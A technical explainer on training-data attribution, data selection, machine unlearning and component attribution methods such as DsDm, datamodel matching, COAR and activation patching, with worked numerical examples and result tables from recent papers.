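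The largest experiment had about 11.4 million chunks. Recovering that many scores from 1,000 measurements is possible only if nearly all the scores are zero. If 50 chunks matter, the number of groups needed is, in theory, on the order of 50 × log(11.4 million/50), or about 617. Lin and colleagues proved the same kind of scaling for retrained networks.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, computing the LDS from 256 subsets. STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18. AirRep, the best alternative, scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest, on which STRIDE took 9.9 hours.

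STRIDE's lead is small, and an LDS of 0.17 is low. Even if noise limited a perfect predictor to 0.48, as it does for single networks on CIFAR-10, 0.17 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.35. On models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B, STRIDE beat AirRep on two of four datasets and scored between 0.16 and 0.40, though the 0.40 comes from a test with only five subsets.

The corrections are also a loose substitute for retraining. Dagli and colleagues describe them as grounded in the effects of retraining, but learn them without using any retrained models. In the largest experiment, each group contained about 114,000 chunks. With the listed settings (10,000 iterations, 8 groups at a time and 2 chunks per group), each correction would be learned from only about 160 of its group's chunks. Most chunks would get scores without affecting any correction.

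STRIDE can run on much larger models, but its results there are hard to judge without retraining. Given the start of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, OLMo-2-7B completed it with a refusal. STRIDE's top match in the training data was advice for federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown.

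## Using datamodels to choose and to delete training data

You can also use a datamodel to search for the training set with the best predicted output. Engstrom and colleagues did this in 2024 with DsDm, a method for choosing a language model's pretraining text.

### Selection by sorting

The goal is to find the k training examples that produce a model with the lowest average loss on some target tasks. A linear datamodel reduces this search to sorting. It predicts the loss on each target question by adding up one coefficient per chosen example, so the predicted average loss is the sum of those examples' average coefficients across all the questions. The k examples with the lowest average coefficients therefore minimize the predicted average loss.

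Suppose we can train on two of four candidate documents, and there are two target questions. A negative coefficient means that training on the document lowers the loss.

| Document | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

DsDm would choose C and D, which should lower the average loss by 0.5. It would leave out A, which helps most on question 1 but hurts on question 2.

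This choice relies on the effects being additive. If C and D are near-duplicates, D may add nothing once C is included. The pair would then lower the loss by only 0.3, less than the 0.4 from C and A.

### DsDm against quality filters

Engstrom and colleagues started with about 217 million passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They estimated the coefficients with TRAK, using four models of 125 million parameters each.

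The DsDm paper compares its method with random selection and with two filters that look for text resembling a chosen source. The first filter is a classifier like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and the second, DSIR, matches the frequencies of words and short phrases. The paper also compares DsDm with SemDeDup, which removes passages that are similar in meaning.

In the main test, DsDm chose text for three tasks together: reading comprehension (SQuAD), trivia (Jeopardy) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The two filters looked for text similar to Wikipedia, books and other sources with a reputation for quality. The researchers then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection and tested it on 15 other benchmarks. These are the average accuracies, calculated from their results:

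| Training text | Parameters | Reading and world knowledge (6 benchmarks) | Other skills (9) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 33.7% | 41.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | 1.3 billion | 28.4% | 41.7% | 36.3% |
| SemDeDup | 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Classifier | 1.3 billion | 29.7% | 39.5% | 35.6% |
| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 27.3% | 40.5% | 35.2% |
| Random, twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 32.3% | 42.2% | 38.3% |

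A model trained on data selected by DsDm matched one that took twice as much compute to train, while both quality filters did slightly worse than random selection. The filters still didn't beat random selection when they targeted the same three tasks as DsDm, so the choice of targets doesn't explain DsDm's advantage. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the filters make the text cleaner but less diverse.

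But all of DsDm's gain came from reading and world knowledge, the two skills closest to what SQuAD and Jeopardy test. It did no better than random selection on the other nine benchmarks. Choosing text for LAMBADA alone lowered accuracy on world knowledge.

The text that DsDm chose often looks unhelpful. Its top passages for SQuAD included a rambling advertisement for sofas and a garbled dictionary entry, while the filters chose passages that read more like an encyclopedia. But a model trained on the passages that DsDm ranked worst for SQuAD did much worse than one trained on random text, even though many of those passages contained questions and answers.

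The two quality filters in this test measure resemblance to a source, but a filter that rates how educational a text is may work better. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) reports that choosing educational text consistently helped 7-billion-parameter models when they continued pretraining in a language they had barely seen. For models with 1.1 billion parameters, it helped slightly when compute was limited and hurt slightly when data was limited.

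### When the top-scoring examples make a poor training set

Taking the highest-scoring examples can produce a very narrow dataset. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which the pool included grade-school math problems and general instructions. The 1,000 examples with the highest influence scores were all math problems, mostly with prompts of similar length. The model trained on them had the lowest training loss of any in the study, but it solved only 26.3% of the math test problems, compared with 38.9% after random selection.

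Stratified selection, which picks examples separately within different groups, recovered much of the lost accuracy. It crudely corrects the same problem as with documents C and D, where each score doesn't account for what the other selected examples already provide.

### Deleting data without retraining

The aim of deletion is to determine what an existing model would have been without certain training examples. Machine unlearning is an attempt to approximate the result of retraining without those examples by modifying the existing model.

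Many unlearning methods train the model to do worse on the deleted examples, but it's hard to know when to stop. If a deleted picture of a husky is one of a hundred similar ones, a model retrained without it would still classify it confidently, so its loss should barely rise, whereas the loss on an unusual picture should rise a lot. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*, and show that SCRUB, a leading method, goes too far on some pictures before it has done enough on others.

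Their own method, datamodel matching, uses a datamodel to supply the targets:

1. Take the deleted examples and a sample of the remaining ones. For each, start with the model's current output and subtract the coefficients of all the deleted examples. The result is the predicted output of a model that never trained on them.
2. Fine-tune the existing model to bring its outputs close to these predictions.

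Suppose you delete two pictures, P and Q. The model's current output on P is 5.0, and the datamodel for P has a coefficient of 2.0 for P itself and 0.5 for Q. The target for P is therefore 2.5. The output on Q is 4.0, with coefficients of 0.2 for Q itself and 0.1 for P, so its target is 3.7. Fine-tuning should change the output on P much more than the output on Q. (In practice, the method does this for the score of every class, so each picture needs one datamodel per class.)

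### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

Retraining gives a different model each time, so Georgiev and colleagues compare distributions of outputs. They train 100 models without the deleted examples and apply the unlearning method to 100 models trained on all the data. For each image, they make a histogram of the margins from each group of models and compute the KL divergence between the two. The divergence is 0 if the histograms are identical and grows as they differ more.

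They do this for deleted images, remaining images and new ones, because a method can make a model forget by ruining it. An older test checks whether an attacker can tell deleted images from images the model never saw. A model that gives the same output for every image would pass that test perfectly but do badly on this one.

The experiments covered nine deletions of 10 to 500 images from CIFAR-10 and three from a set of animal photos. Some deletions were random, while others removed related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining and beat all the earlier methods, which often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

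Unlearning by fine-tuning toward the true outputs of retrained models took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Fine-tuning toward predicted outputs worked nearly as well. Training a new model from scratch needed more than 60% of the full training time to do equally well on the deleted images.

Datamodel matching also kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 89.5% and 89.9% for all nine deletions, while accuracy fell to about 82% for two of them with SCRUB and to 11% for one with simple gradient ascent. The retrained models in this comparison were about 88.4% accurate, so datamodel matching didn't reproduce them perfectly. Georgiev and colleagues report that the match was worst for some of the remaining images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

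The compute figures exclude the datamodels, which required training 20,000 networks on half of the data each, equivalent to roughly 10,000 full training runs. Each deletion saves less than one full run, so the method would need more than 10,000 deletions to save as much compute as the datamodels used. The researchers found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which reduces the number of deletions needed to a little over 500. Using TRAK instead took about a thousandth of the compute. It matched the retrained models less closely but still did better than the earlier methods.

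As the number of networks increased from 1,000 to 40,000, the datamodels' LDS kept rising, but unlearning stopped improving much. This is probably because the LDS tests predictions for large random subsets, while deletions are small and often involve related images. Knowing each deleted image's effect on itself was enough for random deletions, but when the deleted images were related, their effects on each other mattered too.

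All of these tests used image classifiers with few classes and made one deletion at a time. After many deletions, the model may change so much that the datamodels need recalibrating. Even if a model's outputs match those of retrained models, its weights could still contain traces of the deleted data.

Unlearning can also be used for attribution. *GUDA* (2026) uses it to approximate the image generator that would result from removing a whole group of training images, such as one artistic style. It then uses these approximate models to attribute generated images to groups, and checks the results against real retraining.

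### Choosing which robot demonstrations to collect

DsDm chooses among passages that already exist. In robotics, people often have to create the data by steering a robot through a task, so it would help to know which demonstrations are worth collecting. Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, use data attribution to decide. Their method is for robots that will work in places where collecting data is difficult, such as a customer's home:

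1. A vision-language model sees a video of the target task and proposes related tasks in other rooms. People collect a few demonstrations of each.
2. MAGIC gives each demonstration a metagradient score for its effect on the robot's loss on a small set of demonstrations from the target setting.
3. The method averages the scores for each task, and people collect the next batch from the task with the best average.
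4. The process repeats with new scores, since a task becomes less useful once the robot has seen enough of it. From time to time, the vision-language model sees the tasks ranked by score and proposes new ones.

In real-robot tests on four tasks, average success with GUILD was about 25% higher than when people collected data evenly across tasks the vision-language model had proposed. With a fixed pool of 49 tasks, training on GUILD's selection worked better than using the entire pool, even though the pool included data from the target room. However, each success rate comes from only 20 attempts, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

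Dass and colleagues also asked eight roboticists to plan data collection for three simulated tasks. GUILD did better than their average, though individual experts occasionally beat it on a task.

It's less clear how much of this success comes from the scores. For two of the simulated tasks, datasets with higher average scores led to more successful robots, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.78. For the third, the correlation was −0.23, possibly because the scores predict how closely the robot imitates the target demonstrations, and a robot can imitate them more closely on average and still fail the task. Success also depends on the proposed tasks. Switching to a different vision-language model lowered success from 70% to 52% on one task and raised it from 57% to 64% on another.

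Computing the scores took 10 to 15 minutes per round on four GPUs, while collecting the real demonstrations took 15 to 30 minutes. Attribution is easier to justify here than in pretraining, where more text is usually easy to get.

### Should pretraining decisions be the test?

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. They also argue that the examples with the most influence in the past may not be the best ones to train on next. A text that taught a model to add may be useless once the model can add, while a text on algebra that had little effect early on may become valuable. Removing a document from past training and adding it to future training are different changes, so estimating the effect of one doesn't establish the effect of the other.

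They therefore want researchers to look for reusable properties of helpful data as well as rank documents. Researchers would use attribution to find a candidate property, then test it in an experiment. Developers could then use that property to select new text without computing attribution scores again.

In a 2025 study of toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. The researchers then looked at individual tokens and found that the document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outliers. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. But it's unknown whether this would beat a simple toxicity classifier once the compute used for attribution is included.

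Matlin and colleagues propose a comparison that would include it. They would test rules found through attribution against selection methods that need less compute, using new text and giving each side the same total compute. They say their position fails if the rules don't do better. They report no experiments of their own.

DsDm's main result would probably fail this kind of test. Computing its scores took about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a small model. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that's about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, more than four times the 2 × 10²⁰ needed to train the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training on random text with twice the compute worked just as well. Engstrom and colleagues expect the scoring to be worthwhile when developers train much larger models or reuse the scores. That's plausible, but they didn't test selected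 data on a model larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

Accurate counterfactuals are useful even if they don't improve pretraining. When a company has to delete a customer's records, it wants a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on them, whether or not those records would help the next model. Deletion also requires more accurate scores than selection does. If every coefficient were ten times too large, DsDm would still choose the same documents, but datamodel matching would train the model toward the wrong outputs.

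Benchmark results are also a noisy way to judge attribution. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, retraining on an identical selection changed math accuracy by up to 8.9 percentage points. If a selection fails, either the idea about which data helps or the influence estimates may be wrong. Matlin and colleagues recommend checking the estimates against small retrained models to distinguish these causes.

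## Component attribution: predicting the effect of ablating parts of a model

A datamodel predicts how a model would have behaved with different training data. Similarly, you can ask how a trained model would behave with some of its parts disabled. For example, would an image classifier still recognize a husky if 200 of its filters were switched off?

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call this task component modeling. The goal is to predict a trained model's output on one example after ablating any set of the model's components. Ablating a component means overriding it, most simply by setting its weights to zero. A component can be any part of the computation a researcher chooses to study. In an image classifier, it might be a convolution filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. In a transformer,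 the architecture behind most language models, it might be an attention head, which moves information between words, or a single row of a weight matrix.

The network's own computation determines the effect of every ablation, but it is far too complicated to interpret. Component attribution is a simpler, linear version of the task. Each component has one fixed score for the target, and the prediction is

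predicted margin = b + (sum of the scores of the components still switched on),

where b is a constant.

### How COAR fits the scores

COAR (component attribution via regression) uses the same kind of regression that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to random subsets of training data:

1. Choose the components and a way of ablating them.
2. Draw a random set containing a fixed share of the components, such as 10%, and set their weights to zero.
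3. Run the network on the target and record the margin.
4. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components left on.

Each repetition takes one forward pass and no training.

Suppose a network has three filters, A, B and C, and four ablations give these margins for the husky:

| Filters off | Margin | Equation |
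|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | b + w_B + w_C = 0.8 |
| A and C | 1.3 | b + w_B = 1.3 |
| B and C | 1.7 | b + w_A = 1.7 |
| A and B | 0.0 | b + w_C = 0.0 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w_C = −0.5. The last equation then gives b = 0.5, and the other two give w_B = 0.8 and w_A = 1.2. Filter C has a negative score, so it lowers the husky's margin, perhaps because it responds to something that huskies share with wolves.

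We can now predict the effect of an ablation we haven't tried. With only C off, the predicted margin is 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5. If the actual margin is 2.2, the filters must interact, because the prediction would be exact in an additive network.

A component's score can also differ from its leave-one-out effect. If the margin is 1.6 with all three filters on, switching off A alone lowers it by 0.8, but A's score is 1.2. They can differ because the regression, as with training examples, also uses runs in which other filters are off, and A may matter more in those runs.

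The ablated sets in this example vary in size, while COAR's are all the same size. Using a single size leaves the overall level of the scores ambiguous, as in a linear datamodel. Shah and colleagues test one size at a time and measure correlation, so their results can't show whether that level is right.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test COAR, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of components and compared the actual margins with the predicted ones. They computed the correlation between the two separately for each target and then averaged the correlations, so differences between easy and hard images can't inflate the result.

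| Model | Data | Components | Share ablated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| CLIP | Photos of household objects | 82,944 rows | 3% | About 0.7 |
| GPT-2 | Short stories | 64,512 rows | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions | 55,552 blocks of 10 rows | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, again with 82,944 rows as components, COAR also predicted the effects of ablations better than all four simpler methods tested.

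Ablating the same filters always gives the same margin, so noise between runs doesn't limit these correlations. For the ResNet-18, the regression used 50,000 runs, or about 22 per filter, so errors in the estimated scores should be small. The square of 0.74 is about 0.55, so the sum of the scores explains a little over half of the variation in a typical image's margin. Interactions between filters probably account for most of the rest.

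The result for Phi-2, a language model, is harder to interpret because there were fewer than two runs per component, so the estimation error could be large. The figure for GPT-2 may be higher partly because the output was the average margin over all the words in a story, which probably changes more smoothly than the answer to a single question.

Predictions become less accurate when more components are ablated than in the runs used for fitting. For the ResNet-18, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.74 with 10% of filters ablated, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. Fitting the scores at a higher fraction improves predictions for larger ablations but worsens them for small ones. There is also a limit to how high the fraction can be, because ablating 15% of the filters greatly reduces a ResNet's accuracy, and the behaviour of a badly damaged network is a poor guide to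 how the working network uses its components. Vision transformers tolerated this much ablation better.

Forward passes account for most of the computation. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 per target image for the ResNet-50, but found that a fifth to a half as many would give similar scores. For the ResNet-18, using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65.

### Simpler scores and activation patching

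The obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which ablates each component alone and scores it by the difference between the model's outputs with and without it. The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign from the one its prediction formula needs. On the ResNet-50, leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the true margins, compared with 0.65 for COAR. COAR still did better with a fifth of its data, about 20,000 runs compared with 22,720 for leave-one-out, so its extra runs don't explain its advantage. A more likely explanation is that the test switches off 1,136 filters at once, while leave-one-out measures each filter's effect with all the others on.

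A second baseline estimates the leave-one-out effect as the gradient of the margin with respect to a component's weights, multiplied by the change that ablation would make to those weights. One backward pass gives a score for every component, but the estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly as the weights go to zero. The other two baselines, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt a method for scoring input pixels. Both had low correlations in all three image experiments.

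Researchers who study the internal workings of language models use close relatives of the first two baselines. Activation patching resembles leave-one-out, but it replaces a component's output instead of its weights, usually with the output from a different prompt. Suppose we want to know which attention heads matter when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save the output of one head.
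2. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt, but override that head's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the score of "Paris" falls relative to the score of "Rome".

A large fall means the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Testing every head this way takes a separate run for each head.

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all of these effects at once. For an activation h, the estimated fall is

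(h on the original prompt − h on the other prompt) × (derivative of the output with respect to h).

If h is 0.8 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.3 on the Colosseum prompt, and the derivative is 2, the estimated fall is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1.0. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, warn that such gradient methods can miss components that have a real effect. Integrated gradients, a version that takes more computation, averages the derivative over several points between the two prompts.

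Patching can also go in the other direction, by restoring one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt while the model runs on the Colosseum prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the original answer, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can supply the fact on its own, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, but restoring one brings back "Paris".

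The same guide reports that most patching effects add up when measured in logits, while probabilities distort them, much as they do for datamodels. But even logit effects aren't guaranteed to add up. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sums the scores of attention heads without assuming that the total equals the true effect of changing the heads together, because later layers and the final normalization can be nonlinear. It tests the selected heads by both patching and ablation, since a group can pass one test and fail the other.

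### Choosing a replacement value

Setting a component's weights to zero leaves it in the network, so later layers still receive an output from it, which may be unlike anything they received during training. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and describe COAR's goal as predicting the effect of that disruption.

Suppose a filter outputs about 5 for every image. Its output contributes no information about whether the image shows a husky, but the later layers were trained with that 5 present, so zeroing the filter could ruin the prediction. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many images, would change almost nothing because that average is also about 5. Patching would have little effect for the same reason.

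Some attention heads in language models may behave like this filter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed a single head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on math, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks, and the model often repeated itself. Another head, in the first layer, also affected many tasks and attended almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. They ablated heads only by zeroing them, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from losing information and how much came from giving later layers an unfamiliar input.

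To check whether COAR depends on zeroing, Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the ResNet-18's filters instead. The resulting scores were similar to those from zeroing and also predicted its effects. Because halving disrupts the network less, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%. But halving is a milder version of zeroing, so this test doesn't show that scores based on mean ablation or patching would agree.

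*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations. But patching requires a suitable second prompt, and the result depends on which one you choose. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the prompt is corrupted or how the effect is measured could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also found tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption make the model behave abnormally.

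### From scores to edits

If you can predict the effect of any ablation, you can look for one that changes the model in a useful way. COAR-EDIT searches for components that matter for a set of target images but not for a set of reference images:

1. Compute COAR scores for every image in both sets.
2. For each component, compute

 τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R),

 where μ is the component's average score, σ² is the variance of its scores, n is the number of images, and T and R stand for target and reference.
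3. To lower the margins of the target images, ablate the k components with the highest τ. To raise them, ablate the k with the lowest.

This is the statistic from a two-sample t-test. Suppose a filter has an average score of 0.30 on ten target images and 0.02 on fifty reference images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both sets. Then τ is 0.28/0.035, or about 8, and the filter is a good candidate to ablate to lower the targets' margins. A filter that averages 0.5 on both sets has a τ of zero. Ablating it would lower the targets' margins more than ablating the first filter would, but it would lower the reference images' margins just as much as the targets'.

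Shah and colleagues tried this on five kinds of edit. In one, ablating three of the ResNet-50's filters changed its prediction for an ImageNet photo from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could fix every mistake in the validation set this way, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. However, each fix is a separate edit to the original network, so this doesn't correct all the mistakes at once.

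The other edits affected whole groups of images:

| Goal | Components ablated | Accuracy on the affected images, before | After | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" (ImageNet) | 8 filters | 66% | 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group (Waterbirds) | 210 filters | 64% | 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group (CelebA) | 26 filters | 47% | 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
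| Ignore a planted trigger (CIFAR-10) | 25 filters | 37% | 84% | Changed by at most 1% |
| Ignore misleading text in photos (CLIP) | 300 rows | 51% | 89% | Accuracy without text preserved |

In Waterbirds, most waterbirds in the training set appear against water, so the network does badly on waterbirds shown against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the network does worst on blond men. For the planted trigger, the researchers added a small blue square to half of the airplane pictures in the training data. The network learned to associate the square with airplanes and often misclassified other pictures that contained it.

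These edits require no training and only a few example images. But Shah and colleagues chose how many components to ablate for Waterbirds and CelebA by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires a group label for each image. For the trigger, they used pairs of images with and without the square, so they already knew what to look for. They didn't try edits based on leave-one-out scores, so it's unclear how much these results depend on COAR's greater accuracy.

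The COAR paper says that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and suggests combining COAR with fine-tuning to make more precise changes. It also cites a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that knowing where a language model stores a fact doesn't necessarily help with editing it.

### Attention heads in larger models

Attention heads are larger than filters or rows, and there are far fewer of them. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used COAR's regression to find which heads carry information from an image to the text in ten models that answer questions about pictures. They asked each model to name the main object in a photo, and used mean ablation to block random sets of heads from reading the image.

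Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the output, probably because other heads compensated. But the regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model. This is higher than the 55% for the ResNet-18, perhaps because blocking a head's access to the image is a narrower intervention than setting all its weights to zero.

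Kim and colleagues then blocked every head and restored them in order of score until the output had recovered to 80% of its normal level. When they started from the intact model and blocked heads in the same order, they had to block many more heads than they had restored to bring the output below 20%. The models therefore seem to have spare heads that can do the same job, and larger models had more of them. The heads that attended most to the image didn't necessarily have high scores.

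Bair and colleagues wanted to find the heads behind a whole skill, such as math, so they predicted accuracy on a set of questions instead of the margin on one input. They assumed that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, which allowed them to fit a LASSO to very few runs. These are the results of zeroing the five heads that each method ranked highest in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024:

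| Search method | Evaluations of the model | Drop in math accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One head at a time, repeated after each removal | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| One head at a time, once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Random sets and LASSO | 100 | 48.4 |

The LASSO found an equally damaging set with about a tenth as many evaluations as the simpler one-by-one search. Its result is less impressive across three seeds, with an average drop of 40.6 points. General benchmarks fell by only about one point. Repeating the search after each removal gave the best result, which suggests that interactions matter even among a few heads.

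The LASSO did not reliably recover the same heads as the one-by-one search. On average, a third of the top five heads matched with 100 evaluations, and about half matched with 300. This mismatch matters less than it seems because ablating just two heads caused a drop of 35 points. Earlier research on arithmetic had identified the same two heads and found that one attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These heads are necessary for math but not sufficient, since the model did badly when the researchers kept only the task's heads and zeroed most of the others.

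Interactions become more useful when the goal is to remove many heads. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to the results of random ablations and extracted the most important interactions from them. They used these to prune heads from three groups of layers in Llama 3.1 8B while preserving its accuracy on US history questions. The pruned model was more accurate than one pruned with a LASSO at every level of pruning they tested. Interactions explained more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The experiment covered only one model and one school subject.

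### Learning a ranking directly

You can also train the scores by gradient descent. At each step, the method from Arora and colleagues picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and patches the others with activations from a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. Because k varies, one training run produces a ranking that works for sets of any size.

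In September 2026 this method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the components behind a behavior in four language models. It scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how strongly the model favors the right answer with only the top-ranked components intact, relative to the full model, and averages this over sets of different sizes. A method that reproduced the full model's preference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that, with only the selected components intact, the model often favored the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did.

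This makes the method very good at finding components that support an answer, but it doesn't show that those components reproduce the model's normal behavior. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large sets, and they propose a second measure based on whether the answer is still right. Their scores also only rank the components, so unlike COAR's, they can't be used to predict the output after a particular ablation.

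### Comparing scores with knockouts in Pythia

All of these methods intervene on the model or use gradients. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) instead computes scores from an ordinary forward pass, then checks them against ablations.

The method relies on the structure of a transformer. Each attention head, and each MLP (a layer that processes every word separately), adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. We can therefore calculate how much one component's output contributes to the numbers that determine where a later head attends, or which neurons become active in a later MLP. For a later MLP, the score is the size of this contribution. For a later attention head, it is how much the contribution varies between words, because adding the same amount for every word leaves attention unchanged.

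To test the scores, the researchers used five models from the Pythia family, a set of open language models of different sizes. They subtracted one component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or to all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They then computed the rank correlation between scores and damage within each layer, and averaged over layers:

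| Model size (parameters) | Components tested | Correlation, attention | Correlation, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4 billion | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The scores predicted the damage well at every size, and better for MLPs than for attention. But the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose about five components per layer to span the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than components with similar scores. They also removed one component at a time, so the results don't show whether the scores can predict the effect of removing several together. The scores and the damage are also averages over many sentences, whereas COAR predicts the output on a single input.

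A component can also contribute a lot to an answer without being important for the task. Chen and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Their method, which traces credit for the answer back through the network, assigned a large share to attention heads in the first layer. Those heads still received high credit in matched sentences where no name was repeated. Heads that earlier patching experiments had linked to the task were among the main contributors much less often in the matched sentences, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in the third to seventh layers.

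The researchers suggest that the first-layer heads act like a constant that the model adds for every prompt, similar to the filter that always outputs 5. To distinguish these heads from the ones specific to the task, the researchers needed a matched set of sentences that don't involve the task. Some tasks have no obvious matched set, and the researchers had none when they studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

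## How far the analogy between data and components goes

COAR applies to components the same regression that Ilyas and colleagues applied to training data. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 compare as follows:

| | Datamodel | COAR |
|---|---|---|
| What is switched off | Training images | Convolution filters |
| Number of units | 50,000 | 2,306 |
| Share switched off in each run | 50% | 10% |
| Cost of one true answer | A training run (17 seconds) | A forward pass |
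| Runs | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| What is random | The subset, the starting weights and the order of the data | The subset |
| What a score means | The image's effect on the margin, averaged over newly trained networks | The filter's effect on the margin of one existing network |

The datamodel uses six runs per image, and COAR uses about 22 per filter. Only the datamodel's runs contain seed noise, so only the datamodel needs an L1 penalty. The same pool of networks can be used to fit datamodels for every target, but the compute COAR requires grows in proportion to the number of targets.

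### One formula for four kinds of attribution

Both methods fit the same formula to the results of random runs:

predicted output = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

Each v is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) calls this approach surrogate modeling and notes that it also works for input features and for text in a prompt.

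LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, applies the same approach to input features. To explain why a model rated a film review as positive, LIME hides random sets of words, records the model's scores and fits a sparse linear function to them. It gives more weight to versions closer to the original review, because the function is only meant to describe the model's behavior near that input. ContextCite, from 2024, applies the approach to prompts. If a language model answers a question about an article, ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the article and measures how the probability of the answer changes. This takes at least 32 forward passes per answer.

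The other main techniques also exist for each kind of unit. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, list dozens of methods, including these:

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one unit at a time | Occlusion (cover part of an image) | Leave-one-out | Activation patching |
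| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First derivatives | Gradient × input | Dot product of gradients | Attribution patching |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. A unit's value is the average change in the output when you add it, over every order in which you could add all the units. With n units, this is

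φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

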